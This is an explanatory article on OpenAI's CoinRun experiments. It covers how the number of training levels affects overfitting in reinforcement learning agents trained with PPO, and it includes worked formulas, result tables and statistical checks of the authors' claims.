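# The CoinRun experiments: how the number of training levels affects overfitting in reinforcement learning

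## Why reinforcement learning agents need separate test levels

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at the AI company OpenAI built to test how well game-playing programs handle levels they have never seen. A generator makes the levels, so the researchers could have as many as they wanted. In December 2018 they published experiments in which they trained programs on 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Programs trained on only a few hundred levels solved almost all of those but failed on many of the new ones. Closing this gap took thousands of training levels (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

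Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using only a score as feedback.

### Agents, rewards and policies

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and a coin lies at the right end, with pits and monsters in between. The *agent* is the program that controls the character. At each *timestep* it receives an *observation*, a small colour picture of the character's surroundings, and returns an *action*, such as a step to the right or a jump. The game then produces the next picture and a *reward*, which is a fixed positive number for getting the coin and zero for everything else. A *level* is one map, determined entirely by a single integer called its seed. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the character gets the coin, dies or runs out of time.

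The agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ for an observation $s$. In these experiments the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights. In the standard formulation, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the aim is a policy that collects the most reward on average.

Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. If $R_t$ is the reward that follows the action at timestep $t$, the discounted return from that point is

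$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set it to 0.999, because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish a CoinRun level. At that setting a coin 500 timesteps away still counts for about 61% of its full worth. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it would count for less than 1%, and an agent at the start of a long level would have almost nothing to aim at.

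The *value function* $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from situation $s$ if it keeps following its current policy. Solid ground just before the coin has a high value, while the edge of a wide pit has a low value, at least for an agent that jumps badly.

### How PPO improves a policy

All the CoinRun agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the method the year before. The agent plays for a while, PPO identifies which actions turned out better than expected and makes them somewhat more likely, and the process repeats.

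The policy does not change during the playing stage, while many copies of the game run side by side. In the CoinRun experiments, 256 copies ran for 256 timesteps each, which gave 65,536 timesteps of play per round.

Next comes a judgement on every action in that batch. A second output of the network estimates the value function, and the algorithm compares the estimate before each action with what followed:

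$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Say the coin is worth 1, the estimate at the edge of a pit is 0.4, and after a clean jump it is 0.7. Then $\delta_t$ is about 0.3, so the jump went better than expected. Since an action can also pay off later, the *advantage estimate* adds in the surprises that come afterwards, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

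The sum runs to the end of the batch, and $\lambda$ (0.95 for CoinRun) controls how quickly the weights shrink.

The last stage adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so as to raise the clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} \min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \bar{\rho}_t \hat{A}_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $B$ is the number of timesteps in the batch, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at timestep $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{old}$ is the policy that chose the actions in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of $a_t$ given $s_t$ under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{old}$. The clipped ratio $\bar{\rho}_t$ is $\rho_t$ limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, with values outside the range set to the nearest bound. Schulman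 and colleagues suggest 0.2 for $\epsilon$.

If the old policy jumped at the pit with probability 0.5 and the jump has a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability of jumping reaches 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. Above that the objective is flat, so this batch provides no gradient to raise the probability further. For a jump with a negative advantage, the objective goes flat once the probability falls to 0.4. The minimum matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If the probability of a good jump has fallen to 0.3, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the objective uses that term and the next update raises the probability again.

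Limiting policy changes is meant to allow several updates from one batch of play (three passes through it for CoinRun) without ruining the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit, though a very low score on one task pulled the second average down. The complete objective also includes a penalty for errors in the value estimates and a small bonus for varied choices, which keeps the agent exploring.

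The training loop uses only data from play on the training levels, so its objective doesn't measure how well the agent would play on other levels.

### Overfitting and the generalization gap

A learning program overfits when it picks up on peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. An agent relied heavily on the timer in the corner of the screen, because the time is a good clue to what comes next when a level always unfolds in the same way. Another agent, trained with only the scoreboard visible, still reached the same score on the training levels.

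The same researchers write the size of the problem as a difference between two averages. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of levels that the generator can produce, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ the $n$ levels drawn from it for training, and $J_\ell(\pi)$ the average total reward per episode of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$. Then

$$\text{generalization gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{\ell_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[J_\ell(\pi)\right]$$

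The left term is the average return on the training levels, and the right term is the expected return over every level the generator could make. Experimenters can't test the agent on all of those levels, so they estimate the right term from a large sample of levels that the agent never trained on. (Learning theory also gives upper bounds on the gap, with a term that shrinks as $n$ grows.) In CoinRun the coin is the only source of reward, so the average return is proportional to the *success rate*, the percentage of episodes in which the agent gets the coin. The gap is then the success rate on training levels minus the success rate on unseen levels, in percentage points.

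A small gap between training and test scores doesn't prove that an agent is skilled, since an agent that dies at the first pit on every level has a gap of zero. But *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that someone about to use an agent in a new setting may prefer a method with a lower test score and a smaller gap, because its training results better predict how the agent will perform there.

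### What a score on the training levels hides

In 2018 most reinforcement learning researchers trained an agent on a game, usually one from the Atari 2600, and published its score on that same game. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) described this as a tendency to "train on the test set", and OpenAI's public announcement of CoinRun, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, made the same comparison. Researchers in other branches of machine learning already routinely used a separate test set.

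Researchers had reasons for testing agents in the same environments they trained in. Reinforcement learning theory treats learning as continuing indefinitely, with no separate test stage, and memorizing Breakout is acceptable if the only goal is the highest possible score at Breakout. It becomes a problem when people treat the score as evidence that the agent has learned to play in a general sense.

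Researchers did guard against agents memorizing sequences of actions. An algorithm called Brute searches for good sequences of button presses without using the screen image, and at one point it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. The usual remedy was to add randomness to the game. With "sticky actions", for example, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorized sequence no longer works.

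Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether that remedy also exposes neural networks that have overfitted. They used small gridworld mazes, in which an agent moves from square to square, collects good objects, avoids bad ones and then leaves, for a maximum reward of 2.1. As in CoinRun, a seed determined each level. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and kept other mazes aside for testing. On the easiest type of maze the results were as follows:

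| Training mazes | Reward on training mazes | Reward on unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Judged only by the middle column, these agents look equally good. Only testing on new levels reliably exposed the agents that had failed to generalize. When Zhang and colleagues added randomness to the training mazes, through sticky actions or random starting positions, agents that failed on new mazes still scored well. Their explanation is that an agent trained on few mazes learns something like a lookup table that still works after a small disturbance.

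Practice has since changed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark, and CoinRun became its first game. The normal procedure in Procgen is to train on the first 200 levels of a game and test on the rest. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows it.

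### Earlier tests on unseen levels

Three other groups had already measured how well agents play outside their training levels.

Nichol and colleagues, also at OpenAI, took 58 levels from three Sonic games, trained agents on 47 and held back 11 for testing. Their rules let an agent practise on each test level for a million timesteps, so the benchmark measures quick adaptation more than play at first sight. A PPO agent averaged 5,084 points on the 47 training levels by the end of its training. On the 11 test levels, it averaged 3,128 over the whole practice period and 3,926 by the end of it. PPO without any earlier training averaged 1,489 over the same period, and human players averaged 7,438. Training on other levels therefore more than doubled the agent's average, but left it well below human players. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between the agent's training and test scores is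 due to overfitting, because with so few hand-made levels the 11 may just be harder than the 47.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on General Video Game AI, a collection of simple arcade games. In a version of Zelda, an agent trained on one level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the four other human-made levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of them random button-pressing did better. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth to only 1.91. The researchers then generated a new level for every episode, and the agents got much better at generated levels, but not always at human-made ones. In a version of Frogger, the best agent won 57% of its games on difficult generated levels and none on the human-made levels.

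Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used the alternative modes that came with many Atari games. They trained agents on the default mode of four games, using DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, and tested them on nine other modes. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the agent scored 31.4 in the default mode. In a mode that looks identical, but where some cars change speed, it scored 15.8, about half the score of an agent trained directly on that mode. In a mode with buses and heavier, faster traffic, it scored 0.2, while repeatedly pressing the single best button scores 5.0.

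### What CoinRun added

None of these three studies showed how many levels would have been enough. Sonic has a limited number of levels, and Justesen and colleagues tested nothing between four levels and an endless supply. In CoinRun, the experimenters could set the *level count*, the number of distinct levels in an agent's training set, to any value while keeping the game, the algorithm and the amount of play the same.

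Cobbe and colleagues list as their first contribution the finding that agents need many more training environments to generalize well than earlier work on transfer had used. The comparison clearly holds for the Sonic work, which used 47 levels, but not for the maze study by Zhang and colleagues, which had already used up to 10,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their own work "mirrors" that study in relating overfitting to the number of training environments. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had also found, in simulated control tasks, that agents generalize well once their training data are varied enough.

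The maze results could not show how many training levels other games would need, though. The maze agents received a map of a room at most 13 squares across, with walls and objects in separate layers. Even then, the number of levels needed depended on the type of maze. Training on 1,000 levels almost closed the gap between training and test performance in an empty room, while mazes with long tunnels needed more. A CoinRun agent has to work from colour pictures of a much longer level with moving obstacles, and the only way to find out how many levels it needed was to train agents on different numbers of levels and compare the results.

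## The game, the training runs and the test

Comparing level counts requires a game that the agents can master. Otherwise, a low score on new levels might only mean that the levels were too hard. Cobbe and colleagues imitated the style of Sonic but made CoinRun much simpler. They report that their agents learn to play all its levels nearly perfectly, given enough training levels and time.

### The rules

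The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right. Between them are walls and platforms to climb, boxes to stand on, pits, stationary saws, and monsters that move left and right. Touching a saw or monster or falling into a pit kills the character immediately. At each timestep the agent chooses one of seven actions: move left, move right, jump straight up, jump left, jump right, step down or do nothing. Left and right still work in mid-air, though less strongly. If the character neither gets the coin nor dies, the episode ends after 1,000 timesteps.

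Only the coin gives a reward, so an agent gets no credit for covering most of the distance and no penalty for dying. This makes performance easy to measure, because every episode is either a success or a failure. It also makes the start of training harder, because a new agent gets no reward until it reaches a coin by luck. Once the agent finds coins, the discount factor gives it a slight incentive to reach them quickly, since a coin 50 timesteps away counts for about 95% of its full value and a more distant one counts for less.

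Because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, going for the coin and running to the end earn the same reward. The recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* show an agent that still runs to the end when the coin is somewhere else.

### From a seed to a level

To turn a seed into a map, the level generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty then affects the number of sections in the level, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear.

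This produces a mixture of very easy and quite hard levels, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as a natural curriculum. A beginner can reach the coin on some easy levels by luck, learn from that, and then start to succeed on harder ones. Cobbe and colleagues point out that training would probably be more efficient if the generator adjusted the difficulty to the agent's current skill, but they kept the equal probabilities for simplicity. This also makes it easier to compare agents trained on different numbers of levels. With adjustable difficulty, those agents would have practised on different mixtures of easy and hard levels, and it would be harder to tell whether the mixture or the number of levels had affected their scores.

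The difficulties are equally likely, but their proportions vary by chance from set to set, especially when the sets are small. A set of 100 levels contains 33 levels of difficulty 3 on average, but about 95% of such sets will have between 24 and 43. A set of 16,000 levels contains 5,333 on average, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 120. Two agents that each train on 100 levels can therefore get noticeably different practice, which is one reason to repeat the experiment with new sets.

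Other researchers can also train on the same levels. The code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released has one option that sets the number of levels and another that selects a different set of the same size. If a user asks for 500 levels and leaves the second option at its default, the program uses the same 500 levels as the paper. In OpenAI's announcement, Cobbe and colleagues encouraged others to test their methods on this set so that the scores would be directly comparable.

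### What the agent sees

The observation is a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 12,288 numbers at each timestep. The picture is always centred on the character and shows only the surrounding part of the level, so the coin is out of sight for most of a long level.

A single still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Suppose the character is in the air above the middle of a pit. If it is moving right at full speed, it will land safely on the other side, but if it is dropping almost straight down, the agent has to steer at once. Both situations can produce the same picture, and a policy that depends only on the current picture must then give the same action probabilities in both.

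There are two standard ways to give an agent information about speed. *Frame stacking* gives the network the last few pictures together, so that it can work out speeds from the changes between them. A *recurrent network* carries an internal state from one timestep to the next, which works as a memory. Cobbe and colleagues instead painted the character's speed into the picture, using two small squares in the top left corner. The left square's shade ranges from black for full speed to the left to white for full speed to the right, and the right square does the same for falling and rising. The agent can then read everything it needs to know about its own motion from one picture, so a network without memory is enough.

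Agents learned the game reasonably well with painted squares, frame stacking or a recurrent network. They learned fastest with the painted squares, which all the published CoinRun results use. With the other two methods, Cobbe and colleagues saw the same general pattern but worse performance on new levels. The overfitting they measured would therefore probably have been somewhat worse with ordinary video pictures.

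The squares show only the character's own speed, so they don't replace memory completely. If a passing monster briefly hides a saw, an agent without memory can't detect the saw until the monster has moved on. A well-trained agent occasionally loses a life in cases like this, but too rarely to prevent near-perfect play.

### The nine training sets

The main experiment compares nine agents that differ only in their training levels. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels. After each episode, the program picked the next level uniformly at random from the agent's set.

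The ninth agent trained on what Cobbe and colleagues call an unbounded set. For every episode the program picked a new random seed out of $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, and the agent went through roughly 2 million levels in this way. The announcement describes the agent as seeing each of them exactly once. That is very nearly right. If the program draws $n$ seeds at random from $N$ possible ones, the expected number of matching pairs is about

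$$\frac{n^2}{2N} = \frac{(2 \times 10^6)^2}{2 \times 2^{32}} \approx 470$$

So a few hundred levels probably came up twice, which is about one in 4,000 of the 2 million episodes. A second visit gives the agent almost no chance to memorize a level, so the ninth agent effectively never repeated one. Its score is a reference point for the others because it shows how well the same network can do on new levels when it has no fixed set to memorize.

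The last agent's unbounded set was about 125 times as big as the 16,000-level set used for the agent before it. The CoinRun experiment tested no sizes in between, so if a gap remains at 16,000 levels, the results can't show exactly how many more levels would close it.

Each of the nine agents played for 256 million timesteps, so an agent with more levels could not do better simply because it had practised longer. However, it spent less time on each level. If Cobbe and colleagues had kept the practice per level constant instead, the agent with 16,000 levels would have needed 160 times as much play as the agent with 100, or about 41 billion timesteps.

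The researchers ran the whole experiment five times, generating new training sets each time. This took 45 training runs with the baseline network, which has three convolutional layers, and another 45 with a deeper network. For later comparisons on 500 levels, they ran each method three times on the same 500 levels. The error ranges in their graphs therefore reflect both the difficulty of the training sets and the randomness of training in the main experiment, but only the randomness of training in the 500-level comparisons.

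### Settings of the training algorithm

Cobbe and colleagues used the same PPO settings for all nine agents:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 8 | Training processes that run in parallel |
| Environments per worker | 32 | Copies of the game in each process |
| Timesteps per round | 256 | Length of play in each copy before the weights change |
| Passes per round | 3 | How often PPO goes through each batch of play |
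| Minibatches per pass | 8 | Number of parts into which PPO splits the batch |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | Size of each change to the weights |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | Strength of the incentive for varied choices |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.999 | How much later rewards count |
| $\lambda$ | 0.95 | How far ahead the advantage estimate looks |

The first three rows multiply to 65,536 timesteps of play per round, so the full 256 million timesteps took about 3,900 rounds.

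In each round, PPO makes three passes through the batch, which it splits into eight minibatches of 8,192 timesteps, and changes the weights after each minibatch. This comes to 24 changes per round and about 94,000 in a whole training run. For each minibatch, every worker calculates a gradient, the direction in which the weights should move, from its own 1,024 timesteps, and the program then averages the eight gradients.

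A round is shorter than many episodes. On a level that takes 500 timesteps, the agent is still playing when the round ends. PPO then updates the weights, and the agent continues from the same spot with a slightly different policy. PPO can evaluate the actions so far before the episode ends because it uses the value estimate for the last picture in place of the rewards still to come.

The entropy bonus depends on the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

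$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy of the agent's action probabilities is 0 when the agent is certain to choose one action and reaches its maximum, $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, when all seven actions are equally likely. PPO adds 0.01 times the entropy to the objective, so the bonus is never more than about 0.02. The bonus favours variety when the agent has little reason to prefer one action, but a clear advantage for one action easily outweighs it.

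### How often an agent visited each level

The ninth agent's 2 million levels also give the number of episodes in a training run, since each new level was one episode. At 256 million timesteps, an episode lasted 128 timesteps on average. If the other agents' episodes were about as long, dividing 2 million by the level count gives the visits to each level:

| Level count | Visits per level | Timesteps per level |
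|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,560,000 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 512,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 256,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 128,000 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 64,000 |
| 8,000 | 250 | 32,000 |
| 12,000 | 170 | 21,000 |
| 16,000 | 125 | 16,000 |
| Unbounded | 1 | 128 |

These figures are approximate. The announcement gives an average episode length of 100 timesteps, which would mean 2.56 million episodes. That would be 25,600 visits per level with 100 levels and 160 with 16,000. The average also changes during training, because an agent that dies quickly has short episodes and one that gets stuck can use up all 1,000 timesteps.

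Cobbe and colleagues give a much higher range in the announcement, however, writing that agents with fixed training sets see each level "thousands to millions of times". This can't be right if it refers to visits. A million visits to each of 100 levels would take 100 million episodes. With 256 million timesteps in total, each episode could last only two or three timesteps, but even a very good player needs at least 50 to reach the coin. At the other end of the range, 1,000 visits to each of 16,000 levels would take 16 million episodes of 16 timesteps. The instructions for the released code contain no count of visits that would support the higher range, which is also inconsistent with the announcement's figure of 2 million levels in the unbounded run.

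The range "thousands to millions" probably refers to timesteps, which run from 16,000 to 2.56 million in the right-hand column of the table. The correct range for the number of attempts at a level is from a little over a hundred to around twenty thousand.

Even the low end of that range is a lot of practice. The agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times on average, and although levels were selected at random, nearly all of them came up between 80 and 170 times. The agents also differed greatly in how soon they returned to a level. One round of play contains about 500 episodes. With 100 levels, the agent played each level about five times per round, so every change to its weights drew on several recent attempts at the same maps. With 16,000 levels, an average of 31 rounds passed between two visits to a level, during which the weights changed about 750 times.

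The agent gets more experience from long levels than from short ones, even if it visits them equally often. A level that takes 500 timesteps gives the agent ten times as many pictures as one that takes 50, so long levels make up a larger share of the training data than of the training levels. Levels where the character keeps dying near the start make up a smaller share, since the agent rarely sees the rest of them.

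### The test

After training, Cobbe and colleagues froze each agent's weights and measured its success rate over 10,000 episodes on its training levels and another 10,000 on test levels. Unlike the agents in the Sonic benchmark, these agents could not practise on the test levels. Using the finished agent for both scores avoids a common problem with scores recorded during training, which average over older and weaker versions of the policy.

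The training levels always covered all three difficulties. The December 2018 version of the paper used only high-difficulty test levels. The July 2019 revision, called the ICML version after the International Conference on Machine Learning, used test levels of every difficulty.

Cobbe and colleagues say their code doesn't check whether a test level also appears in the training set, because they consider the chance of this negligible. If the program draws both kinds of level from all $2^{32}$ seeds, the expected number of shared levels is the number of training levels times the number of test levels, divided by $2^{32}$. For 16,000 training levels and 10,000 test levels this is 0.04, so there is most likely no overlap. For the unbounded agent it is about 5. Even if the agent succeeded on all five only because it had seen them once in training, its score would rise by 0.05 percentage points.

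A success rate from 10,000 episodes isn't exact either. If the agent's true success rate is $p$ and the number of episodes is $m$, the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The standard error of a measured success rate is largest when the true rate $p$ is one half. With 10,000 episodes, it is then $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000} = 0.005$, or half a percentage point. It falls to 0.3 points for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.1 points for one that succeeds 99% of the time. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so even in the worst case a measured score is unlikely to be off by more than one point.

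The generalization gap is a difference between two such measurements, so its error combines both:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{train}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2}$$

The standard error of the gap between training and test success rates is at most 0.7 percentage points. For an agent that solves 98% of its training episodes and 50% of its test episodes, it is about 0.5 points, nearly all of it from the test score. Chance in which levels came up in the test therefore can't explain a gap of ten or twenty points.

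The main uncertainty in the test scores comes from differences between agents trained with the same level count, rather than from the number of test episodes. More episodes would measure one agent's score more precisely, but another agent with the same level count can score higher or lower. In the December 2018 version, the standard deviation of the baseline agents' test scores across the five repeats ranged from 0.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the level count, and was above 1 for most level counts. It was largest for the agents with 100 levels, where the choice of training levels should matter most. But it did not decline steadily after that, and it was still 1.5 points for the unbounded agents, which had no fixed training set. Some of the spread must therefore come from chance in the training itself, such as the network's random starting weights and the agent's random choices of action.

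Averaging five repeats reduces this uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeats becomes an error of about 0.7 points in the average. If the average test scores for two level counts both have errors of that size, a one-point difference between them could easily be chance, but a five-point difference almost certainly isn't.

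## How large the gap was with the baseline network

The baseline network, Nature-CNN, comes from a 2015 paper in the journal *Nature* on learning to play Atari games. Its three convolutional layers scan the picture for small visual patterns. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with this network, after training on 100 levels, got the coin in 99.45% of episodes on those levels but in only 66.79% of episodes on new ones. The gap shrank as the level count grew, as five of the nine level counts show:

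| Level count | Success on training levels (%) | Success on unseen levels (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 ± 0.09 | 66.79 | 32.66 |
| 500 | 97.85 ± 0.46 | 70.54 | 27.31 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 ± 1.04 | 78.35 | 11.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 ± 0.77 | 87.58 | 1.66 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 ± 0.53 | 90.04 | 0.83 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five repeats. The test scores come from the ICML version; scores were much lower on the hard test levels of the December 2018 version.

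With 100 training levels, the agents failed in about one of every 180 episodes on those levels and one of every three on new levels, 60 times as often. With 16,000 training levels, they failed in 10.8% of episodes on the training levels and 12.4% on new levels.

### What each doubling of the level count added

The steps in the table differ in size, so they are easier to compare in doublings. Going from $n_1$ to $n_2$ levels takes $\log_2(n_2/n_1)$ doublings, or about 2.3 for the step from 100 to 500.

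| Step | Doublings | Change in test success | Test gain per doubling | Change in training success | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 2.3 | +3.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 | −5.4 |
| 500 to 4,000 | 3.0 | +7.8 | 2.6 | −7.7 | −15.5 |
| 4,000 to 16,000 | 2.0 | +9.2 | 4.6 | −0.9 | −10.2 |
| 100 to 16,000 | 7.3 | +20.8 | 2.8 | −10.2 | −31.0 |

Doubling the number of training levels helped more when the agents already had thousands of levels. Going from 100 to 500 levels added less than four points, and a researcher who stopped there might well have concluded that the level count hardly mattered. The pattern was the same on the hard test levels of the December 2018 version, where the largest gain from a single doubling was 10.6 points, between 4,000 and 8,000 levels.

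However, each additional level improved the test score by less as the number of levels grew. Between 100 and 500 levels, every hundred extra levels added about 0.9 points, but between 4,000 and 16,000 they added less than 0.1. This gain per level matters more to someone who has to design levels by hand than to someone with a level generator, who can double the number of levels with little effort.

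The gains also have to flatten out eventually. The unbounded agents each went through about 2 million levels, or seven doublings of 16,000, but scored only 2.5 points higher on the test than the agents trained on 16,000 levels.

### Where the reduction in the gap came from

The gap can shrink because the test score rises or because the training score falls. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, both happened:

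$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = \Delta\,\text{train} - \Delta\,\text{test} = -10.2 - 20.8 = -31.0$$

About two thirds of the reduction in the gap came from better play on new levels, and the other third from worse play on the training levels.

Between 500 and 4,000 training levels, the gap shrank by 15.5 percentage points, and half of that reduction came from lower training success. Between 4,000 and 16,000 levels, nine tenths of the reduction came from better test performance. By then the training score had almost stopped falling. It dropped from 95.7% at 1,000 levels to 92.7% at 2,000 and 90.2% at 4,000, then stayed near 89% from 8,000 to 16,000.

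The drop probably happened because the agents had less practice on each level, and so less chance to learn its particular jumps. They had to rely more on general skill, which was not yet good enough to make up the difference.

With the unbounded set, the training score rose again, to 90.9%. This is 1.6 points higher than with 16,000 levels, a difference about four times its standard error, so the increase is probably real. Cobbe and colleagues saw a larger rise in a harder variant of CoinRun. They suggest that more levels make an agent more likely to learn skills that also carry over between training levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, their later paper, reports that training scores also rose with the level count in many of the Procgen games once the training sets were large enough.

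*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a similar pattern, in which test scores rose and training scores fell. The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 levels of multiplayer games, and the gap between the two scores came close to zero at around 1,000 levels.

But the gap can shrink without worse play on the training levels. *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of what CoinRun agents respond to in the picture, includes agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels. Their training success stayed above 99% while their test success rose from 62–64% to just over 99%, so nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from better test play. These agents had a different network and trained with larger batches, and the main agent in the analysis played for about 2 billion timesteps, nearly eight times as long as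 the agents in the table. It isn't clear from this comparison which of these differences kept the training scores high. Longer training isn't strictly necessary, though, since the deeper network that Cobbe and colleagues tried stayed near 98% on large training sets with the original 256 million timesteps.

### Why a smaller gap does not mean a better agent

Between 500 and 4,000 training levels, the gap fell by more than half, from 27.3 to 11.8 points. The failure rate on new levels, which is what matters to users of the agent, fell by only about a quarter, from 29.5% to 21.7%, so the gap alone makes the progress look greater than it was.

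A poor agent can also have a small gap. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun for only 8 million timesteps. They averaged 5.74 out of 10 points on the training levels and 5.72 on unseen ones. That gap is smaller than any in the table above, yet the agents missed the coin in more than 40% of episodes. They had learned too little about the game to overfit much. Cobbe and colleagues give the same warning about some Procgen games, where the gap is small only because the agents play badly on both training and test levels.

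Comparing methods by the size of their gaps can also be misleading. Keshari compared two networks on Starpilot, another Procgen game, after 25 million timesteps. One had a significantly smaller gap, but only because it scored lower on the training levels. The two networks did about equally well on unseen levels, so the smaller gap was no reason to prefer that network.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends ranking methods by their test scores first and using the gap as a secondary measure, for example to break ties.

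### Why the unbounded agents are the right ceiling

A test score is easier to interpret next to the best score that more levels could have produced. For this network, that score is below 100%, since agents trained on an unbounded set of levels reached only 90.04%. The missing ten points must come mostly from limits other than the number of levels, such as the small network or the amount of training.

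An agent's training score is also a poor estimate of the best possible score on new levels, because it includes whatever the agent gained by memorizing. Agents trained on 100 levels succeeded in 99.45% of their training episodes, but no agent with the baseline network came near that figure on new levels.

Comparing test scores with those of the unbounded agents avoids both problems. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 23.3 points lower than the unbounded agents, and the shortfall was 19.5 points with 500 levels, 11.7 with 4,000 and 2.5 with 16,000. With 100 levels, the gap between training and test scores was 32.7 points, more than nine points larger than the improvement unlimited levels would have brought. With 16,000 levels, the gap was 1.7 points, smaller than the 2.5 points unlimited levels would have added.

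The 90% ceiling applies only to one network and one length of training. The agents in *Understanding RL Vision* exceeded 99% on new levels, so the game itself allows higher scores. Cobbe and colleagues consider performance on an unbounded set of levels a reasonable proxy for generalization. They still prefer to test with a fixed training set, because well-chosen settings can speed up learning on endless new levels without making an agent better at generalizing from a limited number.

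### How well the numbers support the authors' summary

Cobbe and colleagues found that the baseline network overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and that overfitting was still noticeable with 16,000.

Overfitting was still substantial at 4,000 training levels and became small only somewhere between 4,000 and 16,000. The statement about 4,000 levels is true, but it doesn't give a threshold. At 4,000 levels the gap was 11.8 points, more than a third of its size at 100 levels, and the agents failed on new levels more than twice as often as the unbounded agents did. This gap is too large to be due to chance. On the hard levels of the December 2018 version, the test scores of agents trained on 4,000 levels had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between repeats. Even if scores on the mixed levels varied that much, the standard error of the average gap would be only about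 one point.

The statement about 16,000 levels needs more care, because a gap of 1.7 points is close to the limit of what the experiment could measure. Nearly all the levels in both tests of the unbounded agents were new to them, so their true gap should be almost exactly zero, but the measured gap was 0.83 points. If each of the five agents played 10,000 episodes in each test, chance in the choice of levels would typically produce a difference of only about 0.2 points. A small difference between the two tests, unrelated to memorization, may have added to this gap, and could also have added to the gap for the agents with 16,000 levels.

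The comparison with the unbounded agents is better evidence because it uses only test scores. The agents trained on 16,000 levels scored 2.5 points below this ceiling, so they failed about a quarter more often. The spreads in the December 2018 tests were 1.2 and 1.5 points for these two groups, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. "Still noticeable" is a fair description, although the effect is small and based on only five repeats.

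### What a fixed amount of play can show

All the agents played for the same amount of time, so the results show that, with this network and this much play, it is better to spread the practice over as many levels as possible.

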